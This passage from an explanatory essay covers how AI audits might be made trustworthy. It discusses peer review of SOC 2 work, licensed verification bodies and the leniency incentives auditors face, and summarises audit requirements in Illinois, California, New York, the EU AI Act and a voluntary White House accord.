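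The AICPA has also changed how peer reviewers examine SOC 2 work, as Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes. A reviewer who sees signs of trouble may now compare about five audits led by different partners. Identical wording could come from a legitimate template, but if very different companies have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, the firm probably hasn't met the standards' requirement to tailor its work to each client. A reviewer often can't discover this from a single file, and a customer normally sees only one report.

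Peer reviewers could use the same method on audits of AI agents. An identical risk taxonomy for a bank's agent and a toy shop's agent would be suspicious, but identical test prompts would be less suspicious because a certifier may want to compare agents on the same attacks.

### Licensed verification bodies

One proposal for making AI audits trustworthy is to have the state license the auditors. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, supports a version in which the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licenses independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers that choose to take part must get a certificate from a licensed organisation, and in return they receive some protection from lawsuits. An organisation whose clients fail to meet the standards can lose its licence.

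This arrangement is attractive because elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, while specialists would work out how to measure it. Governments often lack the staff to test frontier models and can't rewrite detailed rules every time attackers learn something new. Private organisations could hire experts faster and, in theory, would compete to develop better tests.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that auditing organisations would compete by being lenient. Developers want a certificate quickly and cheaply, and many of their customers may not mind this, because much of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on other people. A strict organisation would lose clients to a more lenient one. Like Zeltser, Scholl points to the credit-rating agencies. They had government approval, but a bank that didn't like one agency's rating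 could go to another, and the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to change the agencies' behaviour.

The objection is strongest where the standard gives auditors the most discretion. If it requires only "adversarial testing", a lenient auditor can help a client pass by choosing easy templates and a lenient grader. She can do little for a client whose search tool returns other people's records, because anyone can repeat that test. The threat of losing a licence is also a weak deterrent when failures are rare, since a careless organisation might certify systems for years before one caused a disaster.

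Changing who pays would remove part of the incentive. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Brundage and colleagues want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. A regulator could also assign auditors to developers at random, but Scholl argues that this would end the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. A compromise might be to plant faults in test systems and assign more work to the auditors that find the most. Auditors would then compete to find faults, though they might become better at finding planted faults than real ones.

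### What laws and voluntary commitments require

Most current rules are closer to requiring developers to have their procedures audited than to requiring them to show that a safeguard works. A developer can meet the audit requirement by following its own plan, even if the plan is weak.

Illinois has gone furthest of the American states covered in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a late October 2026 summary by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. The state's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it annually. The coalition describes the auditors' job as verifying that a company follows its safety protocols and the law. An auditor could do that without finding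 out how long the safeguards would hold against a skilled attacker, unless the framework sets a measurable target.

California's two new laws regulate AI auditors, but as the Transparency Coalition describes them, neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to place evaluators inside the leading companies and whether to define an adequate audit. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

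New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026. The state can use registration to identify which developers to supervise, but registration is not evidence that any safeguard works.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Such testing comes closer to showing that safeguards work, though the Act doesn't set a general pass mark. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign it must decide who is responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose whether that assurance comes from inside or outside the company.

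The White House accord of 29 September comes closest to addressing whether safeguards work. Desai describes it as calling on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether those controls work. But it is voluntary, and it doesn't define who may do the assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap she describes is real. One signatory could meet the commitment with an opinion as narrow and careful as the one on the retailer's search tool, and another with a single sentence saying that its safeguards are effective.
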